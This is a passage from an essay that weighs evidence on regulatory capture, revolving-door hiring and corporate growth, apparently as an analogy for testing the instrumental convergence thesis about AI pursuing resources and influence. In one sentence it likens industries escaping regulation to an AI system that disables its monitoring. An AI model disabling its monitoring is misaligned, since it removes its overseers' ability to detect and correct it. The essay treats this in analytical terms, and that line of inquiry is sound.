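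Advocacy groups are also weak evidence because influencing rules is close to being their final goal. The Center for Biological Diversity, for example, exists largely to change how governments treat wildlife, so its pursuit of influence tells us little about whether organizations with unrelated goals would do the same. Unions are a better test, because their members mainly want higher pay and safer work, which they could in principle pursue through bargaining with employers alone. The fact that unions also finance campaigns therefore supports the pursuit premise more than another advocacy group would. It is weaker evidence for the cause premise, since companies had three decades to watch the unions' PACs before many of them set up their own.

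## What regulatory capture is and how it can be shown

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, by its own action, steers regulation away from the public interest and toward itself, though people often apply the term to any regulator they consider too lenient. Lobbying reports, donation records and copied bills show that organizations try to influence policy, but showing capture also requires evidence of what those efforts achieved. If capture is common, companies have gained some power over the bodies that are supposed to restrain them, which is more than most lobbying achieves.

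### Capture and things that resemble it

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss proposed a stricter definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They count regulation as captured only if it consistently or repeatedly favours the industry, either in the law itself or in how officials apply it, and if the cause is "the intent and action of the industry itself". A single favour isn't enough, and neither is a rule that happens to benefit the industry.

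Suppose a city commission regulates taxis. It would be a case of capture if the taxi owners had worked for years to keep inspectors few and licences scarce, at the passengers' expense. If the owners argue that more cabs would block the streets, and the commission checks the traffic figures and refuses to issue new licences, that is ordinary influence, and the decision may be a good one. If one owner bribes an inspector to overlook bald tyres, that is corruption, but it isn't capture unless such favours become regular. If the commission requires expensive insurance to protect passengers, the largest firm may gain because its small rivals can't afford it, but this isn't capture if the firm did nothing to bring about the rule. And if the commission rarely inspects anything because the council pays for only two inspectors, it is weak but not captured.

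Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry gets rules weakened or left unenforced. They distinguish weak capture from strong. Suppose a regulation has benefits of $100 million and costs of $60 million, for a net benefit of $40 million. If the industry's influence reduces the net benefit by $25 million, the public still gains $15 million, and the capture is weak. If it reduces the net benefit by $50 million, the public loses $10 million and would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system, so the capture is strong. The definition doesn't depend on the means, which could be campaign money, threats, jobs for former regulators or regulators gradually adopting the industry's outlook.

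### Stigler's theory

The economist George Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. Economists had tended to assume that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, limits on new competitors, measures that hold back substitutes or promote complementary products, and fixed prices.

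Stigler thought industries would usually rather have limits on competitors than cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they hadn't had to share it with every new refiner.

He tested the theory on American states' limits on truck weight in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from the railroads. He predicted that states would allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the railroads mostly carried goods over long distances (trucks competed mainly on short trips), and where the roads were good. All three predictions held. The link with good roads is weak evidence, though, since a state that cared only about protecting its roads would also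 allow heavier trucks on stronger ones.

The rules in Texas and Louisiana are more convincing evidence of capture. Both states limited trucks to 7,000-pound loads if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. A truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves, so the rule is hard to explain except as protection for the railroads. The railroads were shaping the regulation of a rival industry rather than their own, but Carpenter and Moss accept that outside interests can capture regulation too.

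Stigler's other test concerned occupational licences, which make it a crime to practise a trade without permission. He expected a state to license an occupation earlier if it had many members there and if more of them lived in large cities, where they could organize more easily. All nine statistically significant results had the expected sign, but more than half of the results weren't significant, and those often had the wrong sign. Comparing licensed occupations with unlicensed ones supported his theory a little better. Members of licensed occupations earned more and were less likely to work for businesses, which have a reason to oppose a rule that raises wages.

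Stigler claimed only "a modicum" of additional support from that comparison. An assessment in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, calls his statistical analysis crude and notes that he didn't check whether the results were robust. His tests also don't rule out a simple rival explanation, which is that a state might license pharmacists early because a bad pharmacist can poison people.

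### Concentrated benefits and diffuse costs

Voters greatly outnumber oil refiners, so it isn't obvious why a democracy would adopt a quota that costs voters $5 billion a year. Stigler argues that each voter loses too little to do anything about it.

Suppose a rule keeps new firms out of a market with five million customers and adds $4 a year to each customer's bill. The customers lose $20 million a year in total. The five existing firms gain $15 million of that, or $3 million each, and the other $5 million is wasted because firms without new rivals let their costs rise. A customer would need perhaps an hour to read about the rule and write to a legislator. Few would do that to save $4, especially when one letter is unlikely to change anything. A firm could spend $300,000 defending the rule and still gain if this raised the rule's chance of surviving by more than ten percentage points. The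 five firms can also agree on how to share the cost, which five million customers can't do.

The legislator therefore hears from five firms and almost nobody else, even though the customers lose more than the firms gain. Voting doesn't easily correct this, because an election covers hundreds of issues. A candidate who opposed every such rule would make enemies of all the industries that benefit and earn little gratitude from voters who had never heard of the rules.

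### Peltzman's regulator

The firms don't get everything they want, though they would if this explanation were complete. Stigler noticed this but treated it mainly as a detail. His colleague Sam Peltzman built a model around it in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976).

Peltzman's regulator cares only about political support, $M$. Support falls when the price $p$ goes up, because consumers object, and rises with the industry's profit $\pi$, because producers are grateful. Profit itself depends on the price, so $\pi=f(p)$. The regulator should raise the price until the support gained from producers by the last small increase just equals the support lost among consumers:

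$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial \pi}\,f'(p)=-\frac{\partial M}{\partial p}$$

Profit peaks at the monopoly price, so a small change in price barely affects it and $f'(p)$ is zero. This makes the left side of the equation zero. But the right side is positive because consumers would still welcome a lower price, so the monopoly price can't be the regulator's best choice.

An invented example shows the size of these effects. An industry makes its product for $20 a unit and sells $100-p$ units at a price of $p$ dollars. Producers give the regulator support equal to the square root of their profit, so each extra dollar of profit adds less support than the last. Consumers give the regulator 0.75 points of support for every dollar the price is below $100.

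| Price | Industry profit | Support from producers | Support from consumers | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (competitive) | $0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| $36 (regulator's choice) | $1,024 | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| $60 (monopoly) | $1,600 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

Cutting the price from $60 to $59 costs the industry $1 of its $1,600 profit and earns the regulator 0.75 points from consumers. Each further $1 cut costs the industry more than the last, and the regulator stops at $36, where the industry keeps 64 percent of the monopoly profit.

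Even a regulator who cares nothing for the public gives an industry only part of what it wants. Peltzman concludes that a cartel will earn its members less if the government runs it than if they run it themselves. Regulators also have a reason to favour some producers over others. Under the oil import quota, for example, small refiners could import a larger share of the oil they used than big ones, which Stigler attributes to small firms' political strength.

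The 64 percent comes from the numbers I chose for the example, and Peltzman's theory doesn't supply better ones. He deliberately leaves open how the gains are divided, so the regulated price could be close to the monopoly price or far from it. But his model does imply that outcomes are a poor guide to how hard an industry tried, because an industry that gets half of what it asked for may have wanted all of it and met opposition.

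### What would count as proof

Stigler thought economists could infer a law's purpose from who benefits. Carpenter and Moss reject this because almost any rule benefits somebody. They instead require three things to show capture: a defensible account of the public interest, evidence that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry's interests, and evidence that the industry intended this shift and did enough to cause a substantial part of it.

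The public interest is the hardest of these to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers could ask whether an industry has pulled policy away from what Congress intended when it passed the relevant laws. This standard is clear, but it can't be used to detect capture by an industry that captured Congress first. Economists could instead add up the gains and losses to everybody, which requires many more estimates. Engstrom (2013) points out that either way, a claim of capture depends on a difficult judgement about what policy would have been without the industry's influence.

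Like the cause premise, the requirement of intent is needed because an industry can benefit from a rule for many reasons. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research finding that European data protection law reduced technology firms' profits by about 2.1 percent, with small firms hit hardest, and that websites moved their business to large suppliers that could afford to comply. The large suppliers may have gained an advantage over their rivals, but this doesn't show that they asked for the law.

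Historians have also reinterpreted some well-known cases. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers took this as a favour to existing stations, which didn't want competition. Moss and Carpenter, in the book's *Conclusion*, report that a closer look at the records revealed essentially no evidence of this. Listeners and radio manufacturers had supported the refusal as well, partly because it kept costs down. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare and that weak capture may be nearly everywhere. They admit that their standard is demanding enough to miss some real cases, since companies seldom write down that they intend to harm the public.

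### The airlines

Carpenter and Moss think American airlines come closest to meeting the standard. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and regulated their fares. Stigler noted in 1971 that the board had not allowed a single new trunk airline (a carrier on the main long-distance routes) since its creation.

Arguing that this was against the public interest is fairly easy, since passengers would have gained from more competition. Showing a shift is harder. If the 1938 law was meant to protect the existing airlines, the board was doing what Congress wanted, and any capture had already happened in Congress. As for intent and action, a Justice Department official told senators in 1975 that regulators had generally used their discretion in favour of the companies they regulated. That was a critic's accusation, and Carpenter and Moss conclude that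 proof of the airlines' own part "remains elusive".

The fares suggest that the board wasn't simply doing what the airlines wanted. Flying costs less per mile on long trips, and a profit-maximizing airline would charge a bigger markup on longer trips because cars and trains are worse alternatives. Beyond about 600 miles, few people would consider going by land, so the markup should have stopped rising. Peltzman looked at 29 routes in 1968 and found that it kept rising at the same rate. This fits a regulator that made long-distance passengers subsidize short-distance ones to please more people.

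By 1974 the pattern had disappeared. Fares on the shortest routes more than doubled between 1968 and 1975, while those on the longest rose by less than 30 percent, which brought both closer to costs. Peltzman admitted that his model didn't explain the change. In 1978 Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act, which phased out the board's control over routes and fares. *The Role of Antitrust in a Deregulated Environment* (Braeutigam, 1979) places airlines in a wider trend toward deregulation that also included trucking and railroads, the two industries in Stigler's main example.

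Stigler's theory predicts that an industry will win when a few large companies with a lot to lose face millions of customers who each have little to gain. Airlines were in that position, and they did win for forty years. But if they had really controlled their regulator, they should have been able to keep such a valuable arrangement. Peltzman's model fits this outcome better, because it allows a regulator or legislator who depends on several groups to change sides when the balance of support changes. However, it doesn't explain why the balance changed in the 1970s.

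### Large companies that lobby for regulation

Some companies openly ask for stricter rules. In 2009, Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, supported a bill in Congress to give the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Its smaller rivals R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the bill, which critics called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

*Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2026) explains why a large company might support a rule that costs every company the same amount. If every company has to spend $500,000 on lawyers and paperwork, a company with $2 million in sales may go bankrupt, while a very large one will hardly notice. The survivors pick up the customers of the firms that closed, and for a large enough company those customers are worth more than the $500,000. A tax on each packet of cigarettes gives large companies no such advantage, so in the model companies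 of every size oppose it.

They used a machine-learning program to work out from more than 20,000 lobbying reports whether companies wanted stricter or looser rules. In their summary of the results, a company at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support strict regulation than one at the 25th with the same amount of capital. The difference was greater in concentrated industries and where compliance costs were mostly fixed. Companies that had invested heavily in specialized equipment tended to oppose regulation, presumably because they would have to rebuild it.

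I put more weight on the difference between large and small companies than on the overall level of support. Most lobbying reports state no position. For the 2024 version of *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger read about 3,000 reports by hand. Of those with a clear position, 1,434 (79 percent) supported stricter rules and 387 opposed them. One of the programs they trained on this sample classified 97 percent of the positions it found as support. Companies may also avoid stating in a public filing that they oppose a safety rule. If large companies are more careful about this than small ones, the 12-point difference between them is overstated. However, Macedoni and Weinberger checked a separate sample by hand and found no systematic bias, and the difference remained when they controlled for companies' environmental and social ratings, a rough measure of concern for reputation.

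Some of this support has little to do with accepting a burden, because the 2024 version includes topics where a stricter rule can protect a company directly, such as intellectual property and trade remedies like tariffs on unfairly cheap imports.

Lobbying of this kind clearly involves intent and action, but it is capture only if the rule is worse for the public than the alternative. The tobacco law, for example, may have protected public health as well as Marlboro's market share.

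### Control or rents?

Most of the evidence is about rents. All four items on Stigler's list bring in money fairly directly, and to get them, an industry often has to give up some control over its own business. Regulated railroads couldn't freely close unprofitable lines, and television channels went to small towns when a different allocation would have earned broadcasters more. This would have been a bad bargain for industries that cared mainly about control.

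The best-known evidence that companies want control over a regulator is a letter from 1892. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. He expected the commission to adopt the railroads' point of view as it got older, while satisfying the public's demand for supervision and helping to protect the railroads from hostile laws. The wise course was therefore "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". This is instrumental reasoning about an overseer, and Olney had no reason to disguise it. But the letter is one lawyer's forecast and, as Carpenter and Moss point out, it doesn't show that the commission later behaved as he expected.

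Corrosive capture looks more like an attempt to escape control, and Moss and Carpenter think that industries now push to weaken regulation more often than to extend it. An AI system that disabled its monitoring would be doing something similar. But weaker rules also save a company money immediately, so we can't tell whether it values freedom from control or just the savings. Stronger evidence would be companies spending heavily to gain influence over an agency whose rules cost them almost nothing now, only because those rules might change. Buzard and colleagues' finding that investors expect smaller election shocks at companies that lobby is only weak evidence of this.

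Rents are resources, so the evidence supports the pursuit premise for resources. But most of it concerns businesses and tradespeople who want to earn more, so it is weak evidence of convergence. Universities are a better case. Stigler included them among the groups skilled at getting public money, and by about 1970 they were receiving more than $3 billion a year from the federal government.

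## Revolving doors and regulators who come to think like the industry

The revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and the firms those posts oversee, is very common in the United States. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) found that about 69 percent of the people who headed 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022 had worked in the private sector beforehand, and 64 percent went there afterwards. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) found that more than half of 12,869 companies had at least one former federal official in a top job. AI companies have also hired senior officials from the Biden administration, and the Revolving Door Project (2026) tracks which ones.

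### Two predictions

Suppose a bank inspector hopes to work for a bank one day. On the leniency hypothesis, she goes easy on the banks that might hire her, because they are unlikely to hire someone who fined them. On the skill hypothesis, she is strict, because banks want former inspectors who know the rules and can spot trouble, and a difficult case lets her demonstrate both.

She could also be strict with most banks and gentle with the one she wants to join. The economist Elisabeth Kempf found something like this among credit analysts, who rate how likely borrowers are to repay. According to Chicago Booth, analysts who left for investment banks had been more accurate than their colleagues overall, but less accurate about the companies that later hired them. A good test therefore has to cover how officials treat particular firms as well as their general strictness.

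### Patent examiners

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) runs such a test on just over a million applications to the US Patent and Trademark Office from 2001 to 2015. Law firms file most applications for inventors, and many examiners leave to work for these firms. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can start at $160,000. The office assigns applications more or less at random among the examiners in a narrow technical field, so examiners can't choose easy ones from firms they like.

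Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same patent examiner treated different firms, and adjusted for some firms winning more patents from all examiners. Examiners were about 8.5 percentage points more likely to grant a patent to a firm that later hired them. The average grant rate was 63 percent.

This gap could have an innocent explanation. A firm might happen to send an examiner several very good applications, and the examiner might grant them and then decide to work for the firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann made further comparisons to test such explanations.

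| Comparison | Result | Explanation it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Other firms in the same postal district as the later employer | 5 points more likely to get a patent | The examiner had learned that the employer did good work |
| Years of strong and weak job growth | Gap of 16 points in strong years and 7.4 in weak ones | The examiner simply liked the firm |
| Firms near the examiner's old college | More grants, but only from examiners who later left for a law firm | The firm's good applications made the examiner want to work there |
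| Later citations of the patents | 21 to 27 percent fewer for patents granted to the later employer | The employer's applications deserved more grants |

Fondness for a place seems unlikely to explain the college result, because examiners who stayed at the patent office presumably also had happy memories of college, yet they were no more generous to firms near their old colleges. Fondness may matter in other settings. Chicago Booth describes research in which credit analysts who had moved away from their home state rated its bonds more generously, which the researchers attribute to happy memories.

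The total effect on the patent system is probably small, because examiners who later joined law firms handled only 7 percent of applications. They also seem to have been good at their jobs, since the patents they granted received 6 to 9 percent more citations than their colleagues' did, after allowing for patents granted to their later employers. Like Kempf's analysts, they seem to have been lenient toward particular firms.

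Tabakovic and Wollmann don't claim that the law firms arranged any of this. Examiners may avoid annoying people who might soon offer them a job, and if many examiners do this, the records will look the same as if there had been secret deals. If the industry did nothing to bring this about, it might not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

### Officials who keep their pay down

Most studies can identify officials who wanted an industry job only once those officials have taken one. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) offers a way to identify them while they still work for the government. Federal law bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave. Officials count as senior once their basic pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021, so those who hope to lobby their agency soon after leaving have a reason to keep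 their pay just below it.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues examined about 22 million yearly pay records from 2004 to 2021. In 33 of 166 agencies, unusually many people earned just below the threshold and unusually few earned just above it. They estimate that about half of the people in these agencies who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the threshold stayed below it, mostly by accepting fewer promotions and smaller raises. Some gave up as much as $6,400 a year. They were a small share of the staff, since only 4.3 percent of employees in these agencies were ever below the threshold by $5,000 or less.

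The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, is a good test case because many of its staff were exempt from the rule until 2014. Pay there began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended.

The change at the SEC also helps to test the two hypotheses, because it left lawyers above the threshold with less to gain from moving to a law firm. If they had been bringing cases to impress future employers, they should have brought fewer after the change. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that they brought more, which favours the leniency hypothesis. The 33 agencies also issued fewer and less burdensome rules than the others, but that is weaker evidence, because a financial regulator differs from, say, the Social Security Administration in many other ways.

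### Evidence for strictness

Other research supports the skill hypothesis. The accounting researcher Ed deHaan and his colleagues found that SEC lawyers who left for private law firms had won tougher settlements than their peers. Their finding is compatible with the result from 2014, because law firms may hire the best lawyers, who were tough all along, even if the prospect of a job makes each of them a little gentler. DeHaan also told Chicago Booth that the lawyers who left might have chosen cases that were easy to win. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive.

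Duchin and Wang found that agencies took 53 percent more enforcement actions and issued more complex rules under heads who had moved between the public and private sectors than under other heads. They suggest this may be partly self-interest, because complex rules make people who understand them more valuable to companies. A regulator who enforces rules strictly is therefore not necessarily serving the public.

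The evidence may differ partly because the jobs differ. A patent examiner decides individual cases with little supervision, while an agency head works in public, where people are more likely to notice a favour to one firm. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues that restrictions on former officials should consider both the agency they left and the job they took.

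### Former officials and government contracts

Companies may hire former officials to reward past favours or to use their knowledge and contacts. Emery and Faccio tried to distinguish these motives by looking at when companies won more government contracts. The increase should come before the appointment if the job is a reward, and afterwards if the company wants the official's knowledge or contacts. Boeing's hiring of Darleen Druyun, an Air Force official, is an example of a reward. She went to prison for having inflated the price of a lease of Boeing aircraft before she joined the company.

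Emery and Faccio studied companies that appointed officials who had left an agency within the previous two years. In the year after the appointment, a company's chance of winning a contract from that agency was about 2.2 percentage points higher than it had been three or more years before it, a large increase given that the average chance was only 2.75 percent. There was no similar increase when the official had left government longer ago, so recent knowledge or contacts seem to matter.

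However, the chance was already about 2.1 points higher in the year before the appointment. Emery and Faccio don't think this is good evidence of rewards, because they found no larger gains for presidential appointees, who had the most power to grant favours. They suggest companies tend to appoint former officials when they expect more business with an agency. If so, the appointment may explain only part of the later increase.

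These appointments seem to cost the public money. Companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate contracts after hiring a former official, and when they did, the price increases were 24 percent larger. This happened mainly with simple contracts, so more complicated work probably doesn't explain it. Emery and Faccio estimate the extra cost at nearly $30 billion between 2000 and 2018, about 2.5 percent of the $1.2 trillion in contracts that the 15 highest-spending agencies signed with companies in the sample.

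### What lobbyists sell

Former officials who become lobbyists can offer clients knowledge or contacts. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, separated the two by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator leaves office, the lobbyist still knows how the Senate works but has lost a contact there. The lobbyists' revenue fell by 24 percent on average after the senator left, and by more if the senator had been powerful. Clients had therefore been paying partly for access to the senator. They may have been paying the rest for knowledge, or for contacts with people still in office.

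High fees reflect what clients expect from a lobbyist, but don't show whether they get it. In *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, Dwidar and Thomas tested whether former officials help interest groups change federal rules. They drew a random sample of 50 groups, including trade associations, unions and citizen groups, and collected all 1,849 comments the groups submitted on proposed rules between 2000 and 2016. The groups employed 749 lobbyists during this period, 418 of whom had previously worked for the federal government.

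Dwidar and Thomas measured influence with the kind of text matching used to detect copied model bills. They counted the words in every phrase of at least six words that appeared in both a comment and the final rule. They controlled for comment length, because longer comments tend to share more words with the rule, and for text quoted from the agency's own draft, which may also appear in a comment.

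Dwidar and Thomas found no significant link between the share of former officials among a group's lobbyists and how much of the group's wording ended up in the rule. Former agency staff, who should know most about how agencies write rules, made no detectable difference either. The results were similar when they used the number of former officials instead of the share, and when they took seniority into account. Dwidar and Thomas had expected the opposite and call the findings "genuinely surprising".

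The result for former agency staff is the less certain of the two, because only 49 of the lobbyists had worked in an agency and the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Matching words is an imperfect measure of influence, since a short change to a rule can matter more than a long one. It also can't detect comments that persuaded an agency to abandon a rule, although agencies formally withdrew fewer than 2 percent of the proposals in the sample. Dwidar and Thomas suggest that former officials may be most useful before an agency publishes its draft, when it consults a few outside groups in private. Still, their study is good reason to doubt that hiring former officials reliably gives a group more influence over the final text.

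This is consistent with the findings on contracts. A contract goes to one company, while many groups may comment on the same rule, so a well-connected employee might make more difference to the contract than to the rule.

### Cognitive capture

Regulators may come to see issues as an industry does, and so favour it, without any bribe or job offer. This is known as cognitive capture. The law professor James Kwak calls it "cultural capture" in his chapter of Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. He argues that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they identify with (identity), people they consider to have higher status (status) and people they know socially (relationships).

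For example, a bank supervisor may think of herself as a finance professional, admire successful bankers and meet some of them at her children's school. If the bankers and a consumer group disagree about a complicated loan, she may find the bankers more convincing without realizing that her ties to them have affected her judgement.

But regulators may also agree with bankers because the bankers are right. To tell cognitive capture from honest agreement, we need evidence that a regulator's judgement depends on who makes an argument as well as on how good it is. Researchers could give regulators the same argument and vary whether it appears to come from a bank or a consumer group. They can also look for cases where a regulator accepted an argument that turned out to be wrong, and check whether this happened more often when the regulator had ties to the people who made it.

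*Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) examined more than 19,000 SEC reviews of companies' financial statements. Many of the SEC's accountants had worked for one of the four large accounting firms that audit most listed companies. Companies later corrected errors in some of the statements, so the researchers could check whether the SEC had noticed those errors.

Review teams flagged these errors 32 percent of the time if nobody on the team had worked for the company's auditor, and 16 to 19 percent of the time if somebody had, according to McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*. The difference is smaller in the 2024 version of the study, where teams with a former employee of the auditor were about 30 percent less likely to catch an error. These teams asked fewer questions about the incorrect parts of the statements, and when they did ask, companies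 were less likely to correct the error.

The statements were wrong, so honest agreement with sound accounting can't explain this. General sympathy for business can't easily explain it either, because it would make reviewers lenient whichever firm had done the audit. Toynbee says in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that the effect appears even when reviewers have no personal stake. It is strongest in their first three to five years at the SEC, and she thinks it fades as they lose their old professional identity. This fits Kwak's account of identity fairly well.

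Another possible explanation is that some reviewers hope to return to their old firm. Toynbee mentions Treasury officials who drafted tax rules that benefited their former clients and then went back to their old accounting firms with promotions. If reviewers with similar plans leave the SEC within a few years, those who remain will mostly be people who never intended to return, and the effect will fade even if nobody's identity changes. Shared training could also explain the effect. An accountant who learned at Deloitte that a certain treatment is acceptable may not question it when Deloitte's auditors approve it. This would be an honest mistake, though also close to what cognitive capture means.

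The study also can't detect an outlook that everyone at the SEC shares. If all reviewers thought like the big accounting firms, connected and unconnected teams would miss the same errors. Unconnected teams did miss about two-thirds of the errors, but lack of time or the difficulty of finding them could also explain this.

### Careers and the cause premise

Much of the favourable treatment in these studies comes from officials looking after their own careers or trusting people like themselves, which is a problem for the cause premise. If firms pay better than the government and value relevant experience, some officials have a reason to be lenient, even if none of those firms cares about politics. A lenient regulator is therefore weak evidence that firms are seeking influence.

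The officials who hold down their pay behave somewhat as instrumental convergence implies, since they give up income to keep an option open. But they do this for themselves as individuals, and their agencies gain nothing from it.

Companies' hiring decisions are better evidence about the companies themselves. Emery and Faccio found that companies appointed about 16 percent more former officials from an agency in the year after it substantially increased its restrictions on them. This suggests that companies hire former officials when they need them, although much of the relationship disappears after accounting for agency-wide changes. Patent law firms also advertise how many former examiners they employ, so they clearly think clients value the experience.

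Hiring a former regulator doesn't show that a firm is trying to weaken its regulator, since a company facing new rules also needs someone who understands them. The economist Amit Seru and his colleagues found that banking regulators who left for the private sector had tended to be tougher before they left. He told Chicago Booth that banks could be hiring the most capable regulators to weaken oversight. But he also said that companies simply want good people, and the hiring records would look much the same either way.

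Organizations with other final goals also hire former officials. In Dwidar and Thomas's sample, the 12 citizen groups employed 54 of them, an average of 4.5 each, compared with about 12 for each trade association. This gives the pursuit premise some support, although citizen groups often exist to change policy. It is weaker evidence for the cause premise, because these organizations recruit from the same pool of lobbyists, and some of the former officials worked for more than one group in the sample. A lobbyist who learned the job in a senator's office will probably use similar methods for a bankers' association and a charity, even if their final goals differ.

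## Whether firms seek growth for its own sake

Companies may grow because growth helps their managers' careers, much as inspectors may be lenient because leniency helps theirs. Big companies have a lot of resources, but they could have acquired them for several reasons, only some of which support the instrumental convergence thesis.

Suppose a brewery has $10 million to spare, and its owners could earn 8 percent by investing the money elsewhere at similar risk. If it builds a plant that earns 12 percent, it grows because growth is profitable. If the plant earns only 5 percent, the brewery has grown past the profitable point, and its owners would have done better with the cash. The brewery could also hold the money in reserve at a bank, in case the price of malt doubles or a rival comes up for sale. In each case the brewery ends up $10 million larger than if it had paid the money out.

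Of these, the brewery's cash reserve is closest to what Bostrom meant by acquiring resources, because the brewery doesn't yet know how it will use the money. Growth that continues after it stops being profitable works against the owners' goal, so it must either serve someone else's goal or have become a goal in itself.

### Managers who prefer size

In 1959 the economist William Baumol proposed that large companies try to maximize their sales, provided they make enough profit to keep shareholders content. Suppose a company makes its product for 40 dollars a unit and can sell $100-p$ units at a price of $p$ dollars.

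| Company's aim | Price | Units sold | Sales revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | $70 | 30 | $2,100 | $900 |
| Highest sales with a profit of at least $800 | $60 | 40 | $2,400 | $800 |
| Highest sales at any profit | $50 | 50 | $2,500 | $500 |

In Baumol's model, managers cut the price to $60 if shareholders will tolerate a profit of $800. The company then sells a third more units, but its profit falls from $900 to $800. Sales are the company's final goal, and managers need profit only to keep shareholders from interfering.

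Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because sales figures can't distinguish a company that sacrifices profit for size from one that has low costs. If each unit cost $20 to make instead of $40, a company that cared only about profit would also charge $60 and sell 40 units.

The economist Robin Marris gave a fuller account of managers' motives in 1964. Their pay, power and standing rise with the size of the company, but they fear losing their jobs in a takeover. A company that expands too fast has to enter markets it knows less well, so its profit rate falls and its shares become cheap relative to its assets, and a buyer may then take it over and replace the managers. Marris therefore expected managers to push growth further than shareholders would like, but not so far that they invite a takeover.

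### Cash that managers keep

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, applied this conflict to free cash flow, his term for the cash left after a company has funded every project expected to earn more than the cost of its capital. The owners could, by definition, do better with this money elsewhere, but managers have reasons to keep it. Paying it out shrinks the resources they control, and they may later have to ask investors for new capital and explain what they want it for. Rewarding middle managers with promotions adds to the pressure to grow, because companies have to keep creating posts to promote people into.

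Some of this caution may also help the owners, since outside money can be expensive or unavailable when a company needs it. Jensen cites a study of 12 large companies by Gordon Donaldson, who concluded that their managers were maximizing "corporate wealth" rather than the value of the firm. Donaldson defined corporate wealth as "the aggregate purchasing power available to management for strategic purposes", which includes credit as well as cash. This is very close to the thesis's idea of a resource, because purchasing power is useful whatever the strategy. But the sample is small, and the definition doesn't specify whether managers wanted the purchasing power for their owners or for themselves.

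Jensen's main evidence comes from the oil industry. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and the industry expanded. Then consumption fell, which left the industry with more refining capacity and oil reserves than it needed. It was still very profitable, so it had plenty of cash but few good uses for it.

Oil companies kept spending heavily on exploration, even though estimates of what they got back ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents for every dollar. Between 1975 and 1981, an oil company's share price tended to fall when it announced higher exploration spending, whereas other industrial companies' shares tended to rise when they announced more investment.

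The oil companies also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, Exxon bought an electrical manufacturer and an office equipment company, and Sohio, Arco and Amoco each bought a mining company. Jensen ranks these among the least successful acquisitions of the decade and reports that the buyers' shareholders lost money on them. He attributes this partly to inexperience and partly to bad luck, such as the collapse of the minerals industry. The sellers' shareholders gained, so not all of the buyers' loss was waste.

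When Phillips and Unocal cut back under threat of takeover and Arco did so voluntarily, their shareholders gained between 20 and 35 percent of the companies' market value. Diamond Shamrock did roughly the opposite, cutting its dividend by 43 percent and raising exploration spending by $100 million a year. Its value fell 2 percent on the day it announced the changes.

A manager who cares only about profit can still misjudge a purchase, so an unprofitable acquisition doesn't by itself show that managers wanted size. The share prices are better evidence, since they show that investors thought at the time that the exploration spending was a mistake. But managers may have been sincerely more optimistic about oil than investors were. The industry is also a poor guide to how often other companies grow too much, because Jensen's theory predicts unusually severe problems there. Jensen counts free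 cash flow as only one of about a dozen explanations for takeovers.

### Owners who want to stay small

Most firms are small, and *What Do Small Businesses Do?* (Hurst and Pugsley, 2011) found that most of their owners neither expect nor want them to grow much. Typical owners are skilled craftspeople, lawyers, estate agents, shopkeepers and restaurateurs. Many start a business largely to be their own boss or to choose their hours. Barton Hamilton found that the median American small-business owner earned less over time than a comparable employee, which suggests that many owners accept a lower income in return for independence.

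Growth would often take away what these owners wanted from running a business. A plumber who hires 30 others spends her days managing plumbers and can no longer take Friday afternoons off. She would presumably still accept a billion-dollar cheque, as Carlsmith's example suggests, so money is useful to her, but she doesn't want the work and responsibility of expanding to get it.

Growth may also be less profitable in these trades, because a law office or a restaurant gains less from size than a car factory does. Some owners who say they don't want to grow may have noticed this. Their attitude is still evidence against the pursuit premise if the premise is that nearly every organization tries to expand. It is compatible with the theories of Baumol, Marris and Jensen, because those concern managers who expand with other people's money, and these owners would be spending their own.

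### Cash that companies give back

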